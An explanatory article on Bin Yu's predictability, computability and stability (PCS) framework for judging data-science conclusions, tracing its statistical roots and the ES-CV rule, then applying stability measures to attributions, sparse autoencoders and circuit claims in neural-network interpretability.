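# Predictability, computability and stability (PCS) as a standard for explanations, and its use in judging interpretations of neural networks

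## What the PCS criteria are and where they come from

Predictability, computability and stability (PCS) are three criteria for judging a conclusion drawn from data. Bin Yu, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, developed them with her collaborators during the 2010s. She and Karl Kumbier gave them their standard statement in the 2020 paper *Veridical data science*, which presents them as the basis for a whole way of analysing data. Roughly, a conclusion meets the criteria if it predicts observations that were not used to produce it, if the analysis is practical to run on a computer, and if the conclusion still holds after reasonable changes to the data and to the analyst's choices. Most early applications were in biology and medicine. Researchers who study neural networks face a similar problem, because they also report what they find inside a fitted model, and those reports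 have to be judged.

Yu and Kumbier's running example is a biologist who wants to know what regulates a gene. Suppose she measures the activity of several thousand candidate genes in many tissue samples, fits a model that uses them to predict the activity of the gene she is studying, and picks the twenty candidates that contribute most to the prediction. Her list is an interpretation, meaning a statement drawn from a trained model about the world that produced the data or, in other cases, about what the model itself computes. Testing twenty genes in the lab may take her a year, so she first wants to know whether the model can predict the gene's activity in samples it has not seen. She also wants to know whether a competent colleague who cleaned the measurements differently, or used another kind of model, would have found the same twenty genes.

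### The three principles

Yu and Kumbier call prediction a reality check. An analyst states her conclusions mathematically, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that they describe the world. If the biologist's model fails on samples she didn't use to fit it, she has little reason to think that her twenty genes have anything to do with the gene in question. Held-out samples from the same experiment test whether the relationship holds within that experiment, which researchers call internal validity. Samples from a new cell line or another laboratory test external validity, which is whether the relationship carries over to new conditions, and this is usually the harder test. Recovering a known regulator is another reality check and gives some reason to trust a model.

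Computability has a narrow and a broad sense. Computer scientists since Alan Turing have asked which problems a machine can solve at all, but Yu and Kumbier consider that theory unusable in practice. Their narrow sense concerns whether an algorithm is efficient and scales to the data. The broad sense also covers the role of computing in collecting and storing data and in designing algorithms, and Yu's later work adds computer simulations modelled on the real data. An analysis can require a lot of computation. If the biologist has 10,000 candidate genes and suspects that they act in pairs, she has about 50 million pairs to search, and she must repeat the search each time she checks the stability of her answer.

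Stability, the principle Yu has given most attention, means that a result stays acceptably consistent under appropriate perturbations of the data or the model. A perturbation is a change the analyst makes on purpose to see whether the result still holds. Yu and Kumbier call a perturbation appropriate only if the analyst can justify it from knowledge of the subject and of how the data arose. The changes can begin well before any model fitting. The biologist could have framed her question differently, by measuring which molecules bind to the DNA near her gene instead of which genes rise and fall along with it. If her data came from several laboratories, she had to choose how to put their measurements on one scale. With each such choice, she implicitly assumes that her conclusion does not depend on it, and a stability check lets her test that assumption.

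Yu and Kumbier distinguish stability from robustness, an older, related term in statistics. Robust statistics traditionally examines how a method performs when the data follow a somewhat different probability distribution from the one its designer assumed, such as one with more extreme values. Stability covers a much wider range of changes, including changes to the wording of the question, the cleaning of the data and the choice of algorithm. Many of these can't naturally be described as changes of distribution.

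### Older ideas behind the framework

Yu and Kumbier present PCS as a unification of existing ideas. They connect predictability with Karl Popper's view that a scientific claim must be open to refutation. If a model does not predict new observations, scientists can reject or revise it. For stability they cite Popper and the statistician Ronald Fisher, who argued that a result must be reproducible before it counts as established.

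The practical tools came from statisticians who had only one data set and wanted to know how much an estimate would change if the data had come out differently. *Stability* (Yu, 2013) traces these tools back to subsampling, which P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1946 and which repeats an analysis on parts of the data. Maurice Quenouille introduced the jackknife in 1949 and used it to measure bias, and John Tukey used it in 1958 to measure variance. In its simplest form, the jackknife recomputes the estimate with one observation left out at a time. Cross-validation, which David Allen and Mervyn Stone proposed separately in 1974, fits a model on one part of the data and scores its predictions on the rest. In 1979 Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap, which creates new data sets of the original size by drawing from the original observations with replacement, so some observations can appear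 more than once and others not at all.

In the 1990s, the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman showed that methods that choose a subset of variables can do badly when the data are perturbed, since a small change can alter the choice. He proposed averaging the fitted models over many perturbed data sets. This steadies the predictions, but as Yu points out, the averaged model no longer uses a small set of variables, so it is of little help to someone who wants to interpret it. Later statisticians perturbed the data and compared which variables were selected each time. Francis Bach's 2008 method keeps only the variables selected in every bootstrap sample. Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann's "stability selection," from 2010, repeats the selection under random perturbations and keeps the variables selected often enough to pass a threshold.

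The intellectual setting for PCS also comes from Breiman, who in a 2001 essay divided statisticians into two cultures. One assumes a probability model for how the data arose and estimates its parameters, while the other treats the mechanism as unknown and judges an algorithm by how well it predicts. Rewolinski and Yu (2025), in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, describe PCS as an attempt to unify the two, with prediction and computation coming mainly from machine learning and stability from an extension of statisticians' concern with sampling. They also discuss what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, that many different models often perform equally well on the same task. Accuracy alone therefore cannot establish that an interpretation is right. If ten models predict equally well but give ten different lists of important variables, one model's accuracy is little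 evidence that its list is correct.

### Yu's 2013 paper and the ES-CV rule

Yu argued for stability as a general principle in her 2012 Tukey Lecture in Istanbul, and *Stability* is the written version. Its main example comes from neuroscience. Yu's group had helped the Gallant Lab at Berkeley build a system that reconstructed film clips from viewers' brain activity. The team used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to record activity in voxels, cubes of brain tissue about a millimetre on each side. For each voxel they fitted an encoding model, a linear regression that predicts the voxel's signal from a numerical description of the film. The description came from thousands of Gabor filters, each measuring how strongly a striped pattern of a given orientation and width appears at one place in the image.

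The models predicted well, and *Time* magazine put the system on its list of the best inventions of 2011. But the scientific question was which filters drive a given voxel, and on that Yu did not trust the models. The team had chosen the filters with the lasso, a form of regression that Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996:

$$\hat\beta(\lambda)=\arg\min_{\beta}\ \lVert Y-X\beta\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

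Here $Y$ is the voxel's signal at each moment, $X$ contains the values of the filters, and $\beta$ contains one coefficient per filter. The first term measures how badly the model fits. The second penalizes the total absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero, and a larger penalty $\lambda$ generally leaves fewer variables in the model. Analysts usually pick $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which assesses only prediction. When variables are correlated, several different selections can predict about equally well, and removing a little of the data can change which one the lasso makes. Yu observed that the quantity of data was itself partly arbitrary. The experimenters scanned for two hours, say, when they could reasonably have stopped ten minutes sooner. If the list of selected filters depends on those ten minutes, it is unlikely to be a fact about the visual cortex.

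The remedy keeps the lasso and changes the way the analyst picks $\lambda$. Yu took it from joint work with Chinghway Lim, which Lim and Yu (2015), in *Estimation Stability with Cross Validation (ESCV)*, set out in full. The analyst divides the data into $V$ groups, typically ten, and fits the lasso $V$ times, leaving out a different group each time. Each fit $k$ gives a vector of fitted values for the whole data set, $\hat Y_k(\lambda)=X\hat\beta_k(\lambda)$. With $\bar Y(\lambda)$ for the average of these vectors, the estimation stability measure is

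$$ES(\lambda)=\frac{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{k=1}^{V}\lVert \hat Y_k(\lambda)-\bar Y(\lambda)\rVert_2^2}{\lVert \bar Y(\lambda)\rVert_2^2}$$

The numerator is the average squared distance of the separate fits from their mean, so a low $ES$ means that the fits agree. The denominator adjusts for the size of the fits, because large fits vary more than small ones. Suppose two fits to two observations are (3, 4) and (3, 2). Their mean is (3, 3), each lies at squared distance 1 from it, and $ES$ is 1/18, or about 0.056. If both fits are shrunk by a factor of ten, the numerator falls to 0.01, but they agree no better relative to their size, and $ES$ stays at 0.056. Without the denominator, the rule would tend to select penalties so heavy that the fits agree only because they are all close to zero.

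Lim and Yu were interested in the coefficients but measured the agreement of the fitted values, because with strongly correlated variables and only ten fits, the coefficients vary too much to give a usable number. Up to a constant, the reciprocal of $ES$ is the square of a test statistic, an estimate divided by its standard error, for the hypothesis that the variables have no effect. A minimum of $ES$ is therefore the point at which the fit is largest relative to its sampling noise.

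$ES$ can still dip by chance when the data are pure noise, so the full rule, ES-CV, uses cross-validation to set a lower limit on the penalty. Among the penalties at least as large as the one cross-validation picks, the analyst takes the local minimum of $ES$, or the lowest if there are several. Cross-validation tends to select too many variables when there is a signal, so the limit does no harm in that case. When there is no signal, it tends to select none, so the limit keeps ES-CV from selecting variables because of a chance dip. The extra computation is negligible because cross-validation has already produced all the fits.

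Yu applied the rule to the film data, with 7,200 time points, 8,556 filters and 2,088 voxels that had a strong signal. ES-CV kept an average of 24.3 filters per voxel, compared with 58.8 for cross-validation alone. The average correlation between predicted and observed signals on fresh validation data fell from 0.506 to 0.499. Yu describes this as a 60% smaller model with a 1.3% loss in prediction.

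Some of that reduction follows from the design of the rule, which never allows a lighter penalty than cross-validation does. The design does not guarantee that the discarded filters were the wrong ones, and nobody knows which filters are right for a human brain. Lim and Yu found indirect evidence in a second fMRI data set, in which a subject looked at still photographs. ES-CV again cut the models by more than half (30.1 filters against 70.2 for the hundred best-predicted voxels) with almost no change in prediction. They then plotted each filter's position in the image for four voxels chosen at random. The filters that ES-CV kept were clustered in one area, while the extra ones that cross-validation included were scattered across the image. Neuroscientists expect a voxel in this part of the brain to respond to one area of the visual field, and the fitting procedure was not given the filters'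 positions.

Simulations allow a stricter test because the experimenter knows which variables matter. Lim and Yu generated data with 100 observations and 300 variables, of which only ten mattered. With uncorrelated variables and little noise, cross-validation kept 47.0 variables on average and ES-CV kept 24.4. This was a large improvement, but ES-CV predicted somewhat less accurately, and more than half of the variables it kept were still spurious. When the variables were very strongly correlated (0.9) and the noise was low, both methods kept 33.0 variables and scored the same on selection accuracy. ES-CV therefore helps a good deal in many settings but hardly at all in some, and its selections can still include many spurious variables. Lim and Yu also pointed out that a procedure that returned the same constant whatever the data would be perfectly stable but meaningless.

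The last part of *Stability* turns from perturbing the data to perturbing the model. When regression errors include more extreme values than a normal distribution would give, the standard robust advice is to minimise the absolute errors instead of the squared ones. Yu reports theoretical work with Noureddine El Karoui and others on one such error distribution, the double exponential, for which minimising absolute errors is the textbook choice. They found that ordinary least squares is more accurate once the number of variables exceeds about 0.3 times the number of observations. An analyst with many variables therefore has to check stability in the problem at hand instead of relying on a method's reputation in small problems.

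### From failed replications to a framework

Concern about unreliable published research motivated this work throughout. Yu's 2013 paper cites a count of 788 retracted biomedical papers, 69% of them recorded as retracted for error and 25% for fraud, and she thought it likely that statistical analysis contributed to the errors. Rewolinski and Yu cite two more troubling reports as the motivation for PCS. Scientists at the drug companies Bayer and Amgen had tried to repeat major findings in preclinical cancer research, and by Rewolinski and Yu's account only 11–25% of them held up.

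Those figures show that something was wrong but not what, since a cancer finding can fail to replicate because of either a contaminated cell line or a fragile analysis. Later studies, in which many people analyzed the same data, gave better evidence of how much the analyst contributes to the problem. The *Conclusion* of *Veridical Data Science*, a textbook by Yu and her former student Rebecca Barter, describes one such study, which Nate Breznau and colleagues published in 2022. They gave 73 research teams identical data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' answers ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. Breznau and colleagues attributed the spread to hundreds of small decisions, many of which the teams hardly noticed making.

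Yu's 2013 paper dealt with stability in model fitting. The 2020 paper extends the idea to every step of an analysis, from the first question to the final interpretation, and combines it with predictability and computability. Yu and Kumbier also propose PCS inference, which reports a perturbation interval, the range a result covers across perturbations, in place of the traditional confidence interval. They acknowledge that their approach is closely related to "multiverse analysis", in which researchers rerun a study on every reasonable version of the cleaned data, but say they arrived at the stability principle independently.

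In the acknowledgments of *Veridical Data Science*, which MIT Press published in 2024, Yu traces the textbook to a doctoral course in applied statistics that she began teaching at Berkeley in the late 2000s, and that Breiman and David Freedman had taught before her. On the University of Waterloo's page *Veridical Data Science*, she recalls that the book took nine years to write because the framework kept changing. The book distinguishes three realms: reality, the data that approximate it, and the analyses that exist only in the analyst's head and computer. Predictability and stability checks test whether a result from the analyses is still connected to reality. In slides, Yu (2025) adds that "veridical" refers both to the truth of the conclusions and to honesty about how the analyst reached them.

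### The life cycle and its documentation

Rewolinski and Yu's workflow of 2025 condenses all this into instructions for practitioners. They divide what they call the data science life cycle into six stages:

1. Formulating the problem and collecting data.
2. Cleaning the data and exploring them.
3. Looking for structure, such as clusters, without using any outcome to predict (an optional stage).
4. Building predictive models.
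5. Evaluating the results.
6. Communicating them.

The stages don't have to be followed strictly in order, and an analyst who finds something odd at the fourth may go back to the second. At every stage she is supposed to make reality checks and stability checks as often as her resources allow. One suggestion for the fifth stage is to mix real results with fake ones and see whether subject experts can tell them apart, to guard against the analyst's wish to believe her own findings.

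Rewolinski and Yu showed how an early stage of an analysis can affect a later one. They used the work of 19 Berkeley students, out of a class of 57, who had each cleaned the same records of more than 43,000 children with head injuries. All had the same instructions and advice from the same emergency doctor, yet some threw out nearly a third of the patients. Rewolinski and Yu applied one published rule for ordering a brain scan to all 19 versions, and the share of serious injuries that the rule missed ranged from 0.05% to 0.38%. They also drew 100 bootstrap samples from each student's version. The variance between students was greater than the variance among any one student's samples, partly because of a few outlying students. Experienced analysts might have disagreed less. Still, a conventional error bar computed from any one of these data sets would have left out a source of uncertainty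 about as large as the one it represented.

The framework also requires a written record. Yu and Kumbier ask analysts to make their code public and to keep a notebook file (R Markdown or Jupyter) that combines the code, the plots and an explanation of each choice. They published one themselves for a study of gene regulation in fruit flies. The record is meant to let readers find the decisions and disagree with them. For example, Rewolinski and Yu regard the original study of the head-injury data as a model of careful data collection, but the study team released no code for the cleaning or the modelling, so outsiders have difficulty judging those choices.

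### What PCS claims to be

Yu and Kumbier describe the three principles as "minimum requirements for veridical data science". A result that fails to predict, or that disappears when a colleague cleans the data another way, is not yet credible, but a result that passes has met only the minimum standard. Yu and Barter point out that checks on held-out data from the original source cannot replace a test on real future data. They leave fairness, privacy and ethics to other books, and in 2024 they still considered PCS methods for estimating parameters too unfinished to teach.

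PCS also doesn't define what an explanation is, or when a stable and predictive pattern counts as a cause. The biologist's twenty genes might pass every check because they respond to the same hidden signal as the gene she is studying. Yu and Kumbier recommend using PCS to choose hypotheses worth testing, and relying on experiments to determine whether those hypotheses are correct.

### Interpretations of neural networks

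The same minimum applies to interpretations of neural networks themselves. Some researchers who test such interpretations cite PCS, and many others arrived at similar tests without it. Most of their work concerns attributions, sparse autoencoders and circuits.

An attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. For an image classifier, the scores often form a heat map over the picture, and for a language model they may be weights on the words of the prompt.

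A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to represent another network's internal activity as a few active features from a dictionary of many thousands. They look at the inputs that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "names of cities".

A circuit is a set of components in a network, together with the connections between them, that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. A typical claim is that a few dozen attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, are enough for a language model to complete a certain kind of sentence correctly.

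## Stating an interpretation so that it can be tested

Suppose a researcher trains an image classifier to tell cats from dogs, examines a few attribution heat maps and reports that the model uses the ears. Nobody can test this claim yet because she has not said whether it covers all pictures or only those she viewed, how strongly the ears must stand out from the rest of the animal in the heat maps, or whether she expects the same result from a second network trained on the same pictures. She has to settle these points before she can apply PCS.

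### Target, perturbations and stability measure

Yu and Kumbier provide a notation for this. They call the result under test the target and write it as

$$\mathcal{T}(D,\lambda)$$

where $D$ is the data and $\lambda$ is the model or algorithm that the analyst applies to them. In the lasso, $\lambda$ was only the size of the penalty. Here it can be any modelling choice, such as a network's architecture, its seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) or a different algorithm altogether. The analyst then lists the versions of the data she considers equally legitimate, $\mathbf{D}$, and the models she considers equally legitimate, $\Lambda$. From $\Lambda$ she drops any model that predicts too poorly, and she computes the target for every remaining combination:

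$$\{\mathcal{T}(D,\lambda) : D\in\mathbf{D},\ \lambda\in\Lambda\}$$

A stability measure $s(\mathcal{T};\mathbf{D},\Lambda)$ summarises how much these results differ. For the biologist with twenty candidate genes, $\mathcal{T}$ is the list of genes, $\mathbf{D}$ could be 100 bootstrap samples, and $\Lambda$ could contain a lasso and a random forest. Her $s$ could be the share of the 200 runs in which each gene appears on the list.

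Yu and Kumbier also name saliency maps from a convolutional neural network (CNN) as a possible target. A CNN slides small learned filters across an image, and a saliency map is an attribution with one score per pixel. In their example $\lambda$ is the architecture, and $s$ gives each pixel's range of salience across architectures. They warn that results from different models must be comparable before anyone combines them. Suppose the researcher therefore trains three architectures and rescales their maps to run from 0 to 1. A pixel at the tip of an ear scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a range of 0.2. A pixel in the grass scores 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, a range of 0.6, so she shouldn't draw conclusions about the grass. She needs the scores as well as the range, because a pixel that scores zero every time also has a range of zero.

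A better target would be the share of a map's total salience that falls inside a hand-drawn outline of the ears, because thousands of pixel ranges don't test the claim about ears. Her claim could be that this share is at least half in nine pictures out of ten, whichever of the three architectures she uses. If the ears cover 5% of a typical picture, a map with salience spread evenly would give a share of about 0.05, so the claim is strong and could easily turn out false. For a single-number target, Yu and Kumbier suggest reporting, for example, the 10th and 90th percentiles across the perturbations.

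With neural networks, "the data" can mean the pictures used for training or the pictures for which the researcher computes the maps, so she has to say which she is varying. The method that produces the maps is also a choice, and so belongs in $\lambda$. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) makes the equivalent point about circuits. A discovery method estimates an importance score for each component of the network, and a selection rule with its own thresholds turns the scores into a circuit, so the result depends on the whole procedure as well as on the model. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, writes out such a procedure as a list of eight choices, including the prompts, the seed and the size threshold, and takes every option from published code. A specification can also be short. For *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), the researchers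 drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit with each and measured how much the circuits overlapped.

Rewolinski and Yu advise choosing the stability measure in advance, as a careful analyst does with a measure of accuracy. In *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) counted at least 15 stability measures for variable selection alone, and repeated a warning that researchers may, perhaps unintentionally, favour the one that makes their method look most stable. Choosing the target carries the same risk. Yu and Kumbier allow the analyst to try another target if the first proves unstable, but after enough attempts on the same data, one may look stable by luck. They suggest using the training data to find stable targets and held-out data to test them.

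### Claims about the model and claims about the world

The claims "this network relies on the ears" and "ears are the best way to tell cats from dogs" can each be true without the other. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) call the study of the first kind of claim model audit and the study of the second scientific inference, and argue that researchers must not conflate them. An auditor is sceptical of the model and checks it against facts or standards she already has, while a scientist hopes to learn something new from it. Freiesleben and colleagues consider that hope reasonable only after several rounds of auditing.

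The distinction can change which attribution is correct. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows this with Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the input variables. The method adds the variables one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each makes to the prediction. At each step, the analyst has to decide how to fill in the variables that haven't been added yet. The interventional version ignores any connection between these and the known variables, while the observational version fills them in with what the known ones imply, so that a large waist, for example, implies a high body mass index.

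Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and deliberately left out body mass index. For a linear model, the interventional value of variable $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is its coefficient, $x_i$ is the person's value and $\mu_i$ is the average. Body mass index has no coefficient in this model, so it gets zero. The observational version gave it some of the credit, because it is correlated with variables that the model does use. As a description of the model that is wrong, but as a description of which measurements carry information about mortality it is reasonable.

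They then compared the two versions on practical tasks. For a model that predicted loan defaults, they replaced up to ten of each applicant's variables with the average, in order of attribution. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much more, so that ranking would be more useful to a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change. The other task used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40. The simulated response was a sum of gene activities plus noise, which is simpler than most real biology, but the comparison still shows that neither version is right for every purpose.

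Prediction and reasonable perturbation also mean different things for the two kinds of claim. The table applies this to the cats and dogs.

| | "This network relies on the ears" | "Ears are the best way to tell cats from dogs" |
|---|---|---|
| What to predict | The network's own answer, right or wrong, when someone blurs the ears | The species of animals that played no part in training |
| Data to vary | The pictures used to compute the maps | Those pictures and the training pictures |
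| Model choices to vary | Settings of the attribution method, with the network's weights fixed | Seed, architecture and type of model |
| Evidence against the claim | Blurring the ears rarely changes the answer | Equally accurate models rely on other parts of the animal |

A network that is bad at telling cats from dogs can still rely on ears, so low accuracy does not refute the first claim. A second network that relies on tails does not refute it either, because it is a different network. But if the researcher means that networks trained this way generally rely on ears, she has to retrain with new seeds, even though her claim is still about models. An auditor may also want to know how the network responds to a dog with no head, but this is of little use to a scientist studying dogs, because no such dogs exist.

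Freiesleben and colleagues work through a claim about the world with an imaginary researcher, Laura, who uses real data on Portuguese pupils to study how language skills relate to mathematical skills. Her neural network predicts mathematics grades with a mean squared error of 8.9, against 16.0 for a straight line based on the Portuguese grade alone. But no single weight in the network corresponds to anything about pupils, so she has to get her answer from the network as a whole. She makes her question precise by asking for the expected mathematics grade at each Portuguese grade, and estimates it as

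$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat m(X)\mid X_p=x_p\big]$$

where $\hat m(X)$ is the network's prediction from everything known about a pupil and $X_p$ is the Portuguese grade. In other words, she averages the predictions over pupils who have the same Portuguese grade.

Before computing anything, she checks that she could answer her question with a perfect predictor and knowledge of how pupils' other characteristics vary with their Portuguese grade. She could, because the question is about an association. If she had asked whether extra Portuguese lessons would raise mathematics grades, she would also have needed causal assumptions. Her estimate has two sources of error: the limited number of pupils in the average and the particular network she trained. The second accounts for most of the uncertainty. She can be fairly confident for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20, but outside that range the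 estimate could be far off. An error bar computed from one fixed network would have been much too narrow. Even her wider error bar assumes that the training procedure is right on average, which she cannot test.

### The PDR framework

Yu's group had set out its own standards for interpretations, the Predictive, Descriptive, Relevant (PDR) framework, in *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019). An interpretation can fail on predictive accuracy, because the model poorly approximates the relationships in the data, or on descriptive accuracy, because the interpretation poorly describes what the model has learned. Neural network researchers often call descriptive accuracy faithfulness. A claim about the world needs both kinds of accuracy. For a claim about a model that is already trained, predictive accuracy is fixed, so the analyst can only work on the description.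 The third standard, relevancy, requires the interpretation to give a particular audience insight into the problem they chose.

An early version of the paper defined interpretable machine learning only as a way to learn about relationships in the data. The later definition, quoted in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021), adds relationships "learned by the model", so it covers claims about both the data and the model.

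The two kinds of accuracy often conflict. A short list of rules is easy to describe correctly but may predict badly on a complex problem, while a deep network may predict well but be hard to describe. Even when both kinds of accuracy are high, a reader can draw the wrong conclusion. Murdoch and colleagues cite a model of 14,199 pneumonia patients that was designed to show the effect of each variable as a curve. The model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This described the model accurately, and the pattern did exist in the hospital records. But asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and these patients died less often because doctors treated them aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have given them low priority.

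Murdoch and colleagues treat stability as a precondition for interpretation, so nobody should interpret the parts of a model that change under appropriate perturbations of the model or the data. One of their examples is DeepTune, a method for drawing the image patterns that would most excite a given brain cell. Its developers fitted eighteen different models to the cell's responses and looked for a pattern on which they agreed, because a pattern that appeared with only one model probably wouldn't be very informative about the cell. Stability isn't sufficient, though, because a method could produce the same wrong description of a network every time, so descriptive accuracy needs its own tests.

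Relevancy is the least formal of the three standards, but researchers can test some aspects of it. Singh and colleagues showed 11 people explanations from two networks, one accurate and one with some of its weights randomised, and asked them which network was accurate. With ordinary photographs, people did better than chance with only one of the four explanation methods, the one that grouped neighbouring pixels into a hierarchy. The sample was small, but a test like this can reveal explanations that only look informative.

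In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks towards Trustworthiness*, a lecture to mathematicians, Yu (2022) narrowed relevancy for scientific work to insight for "a particular scientific audience into a chosen scientific problem". The audience and problem therefore affect which features an interpretation should score. Her group worked with cosmologists who used a CNN to estimate properties of the universe from maps of its mass. Scores for individual pixels were of little use to them, so the group calculated how much the network relied on each spatial frequency, that is, on coarse or fine structure in the map. Yu also wants scientists to check interpretations against established facts. This makes sense for claims about the world, although it favours findings that experts already expect. It can mislead when the claim is about a model. If a network tells cats from dogs by the furniture behind them,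 an accurate heat map will look wrong to a zoologist because it highlights the furniture instead of the animal.

An example in the same lecture shows how easily a test of an interpretation can become a test of prediction instead. Yu's group had condensed a neural network used in cell biology into a simple wave-shaped filter that biologists could inspect. Training with five different seeds gave virtually identical filters, which is direct evidence that the interpretation is stable. To test stability under changes to the data, the group trained on random 80% subsamples and reported that the predictive score ($R^2$) stayed at about 0.26. This shows that the prediction was stable, but not that the filter was, because different filters could have predicted equally well.

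### What the common measures hide

Most of the common stability measures come from research on variable selection and are older than PCS. The simplest is selection frequency. If an analyst repeats a selection $M$ times, the frequency for variable $f$ is

$$\hat p_f=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_{i,f}$$

where $z_{i,f}$ is 1 if run $i$ selected the variable and 0 if not. It does not show which variables appear together. Suppose two genes behave almost identically and each has a frequency of 0.5. The runs may always include exactly one of them, in which case the underlying signal is completely stable, or half the runs may include both and the other half neither.

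Jaccard overlap compares whole sets. For two sets $A$ and $B$, it divides the number of shared members by the number that appear in at least one set:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two circuits have 20 edges (connections between components) each and share 12, together they contain 20 + 20 − 12 = 28 different edges, so the overlap is 12/28, or about 0.43. The Dice index, another common measure, gives 0.6 for the same pair, because each circuit shares 12 of its 20 edges with the other.

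To know whether 0.43 is high, the researcher needs to know what chance would give. If she draws two sets of 20 edges at random from 1,000, they will share 20 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.4 edges on average, by a formula that *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) gives for sets of any size. About two times in three they will share none. For sets of equal size $k$ from a pool of $N$ edges, Mahale uses the approximation

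$$J_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{k}{2N-k}$$

which here gives 20/1,980, or about 0.01. The observed overlap is more than forty times that, so the two circuits clearly have something in common.

But the comparison depends a lot on the pool of edges. Suppose that only 40 of the 1,000 edges carry any signal for this task, and any sensible method would choose from those 40. Two circuits chosen at random from them would share ten edges on average, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.33, and would share 12 or more about one time in six. An overlap of 0.43 is then weak evidence that the method can tell the important edges from the others. Larger circuits also overlap more by chance. Two random sets of 500 edges from 1,000 have an expected Jaccard overlap of about a third.

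Nogueira and colleagues checked the 15 measures they found against five properties that they thought any stability measure should have. None had all five, and the one that Jaccard overlap lacks is correction for chance. An index that Ludmila Kuncheva proposed in 2007, and which *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) applied to hospital data, does correct for it:

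$$I_C=\frac{rN-k^2}{k(N-k)}$$

Here $r$ is the number of shared members. The index is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for sets chosen at random. The two circuits score 0.59 with a pool of 1,000 edges and 0.20 with a pool of 40. Nogueira and colleagues extended the index to sets of unequal size and added confidence intervals. They also borrowed a scale on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent, though these cut-offs are only a convention.

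With more than two runs, analysts usually average the overlap over all pairs, which can hide a split between groups of runs. If five runs out of ten return one list and the other five return a completely different one, the average Jaccard overlap is 0.44. Ten lists that all partly resemble one another can have the same average. The individual pairs are worth checking because a split suggests two competing explanations, while partial overlap throughout suggests a single explanation that varies somewhat between runs.

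For rankings, *A comparative study on feature selection for a risk prediction model* (2024) describes Spearman's rank correlation as the most widely used measure:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i (r_i-r'_i)^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $r_i$ and $r'_i$ are the two ranks of variable $i$ and $n$ is the number of variables. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when they are unrelated. All positions count equally, which is rarely what an analyst wants. Take two rankings of 1,000 genes that agree everywhere except that the top ten are in reverse order. Spearman's correlation is 0.999998, although the most important gene in one ranking is only tenth in the other. The Jaccard overlap of the two top tens is exactly 1, because it ignores order. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, also use average overlap, which compares the top one, the top two and so on down to the top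 $k$:

$$\text{average overlap}=\frac{1}{k}\left(|A_1\cap B_1|+\frac{|A_2\cap B_2|}{2}+\dots+\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{k}\right)$$

where $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the first $d$ entries of each ranking. For the reversed top ten it is only 0.35.

The result also depends on what the analyst perturbs. Gan and colleagues tested popular importance measures on 25 public data sets. They checked whether each method gave the same ranking after a new random split of the data, and whether different methods agreed on the same split. On one genetic data set, rankings from a method based on random forests had an average overlap of more than 0.9 across splits, while every other method scored below 0.3. Agreement between methods was generally low. An analyst who tested only the random forest method would have found its ranking stable across splits, but would have missed that the ranking could change with the choice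 of method.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need another approach, because their features have no fixed names. Feature 12 in one SAE has no particular connection with feature 12 in another trained from a different seed. Each feature does have a direction in the space of the network's internal activity, so researchers can match features by the cosine of the angle between their directions:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

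A cosine of 1 means that the directions are the same, and a cosine of 0 means that they are at right angles. For each feature, the researcher finds the closest one in the other SAE and counts it as recovered if the cosine is above some threshold. The count depends on that threshold and on whether several features may share a match. Choosing the closest match also raises the score, even for unrelated directions. In a space of 100 dimensions, the best match among 10,000 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.37, although the average is close to 0. Chance matches are weaker in the larger spaces of most language models, but the researcher still has to calculate how weak. Two features with similar directions may also activate on different inputs, so a close match doesn't guarantee that the same label fits both.

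Readers usually meet an interpretation as a sentence, and Mahale tests the stability of sentences directly. A fixed rule turns each circuit into a statement, such as one that attributes the behaviour to the early layers of the network. The flip rate is the probability that two different analyses produce different statements:

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

where $N$ is now the number of analyses and $n_c$ is the number that lead to statement $c$. If six analyses out of ten point to the early layers and four to the late ones, $F$ is 0.53. Vaguer statements flip less often, so a researcher can lower the rate simply by saying less.

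None of these measures shows whether two different circuits carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found circuits with different edges that did, while Mahale, with another model and task, found that circuits with little overlap also behaved differently. A low Jaccard overlap is therefore compatible with one mechanism or with several. A researcher making a claim about the mechanism should include the circuit's behaviour in the target, for example by running each circuit on the same prompts and comparing the answers.

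## Testing predictions before interpreting a model

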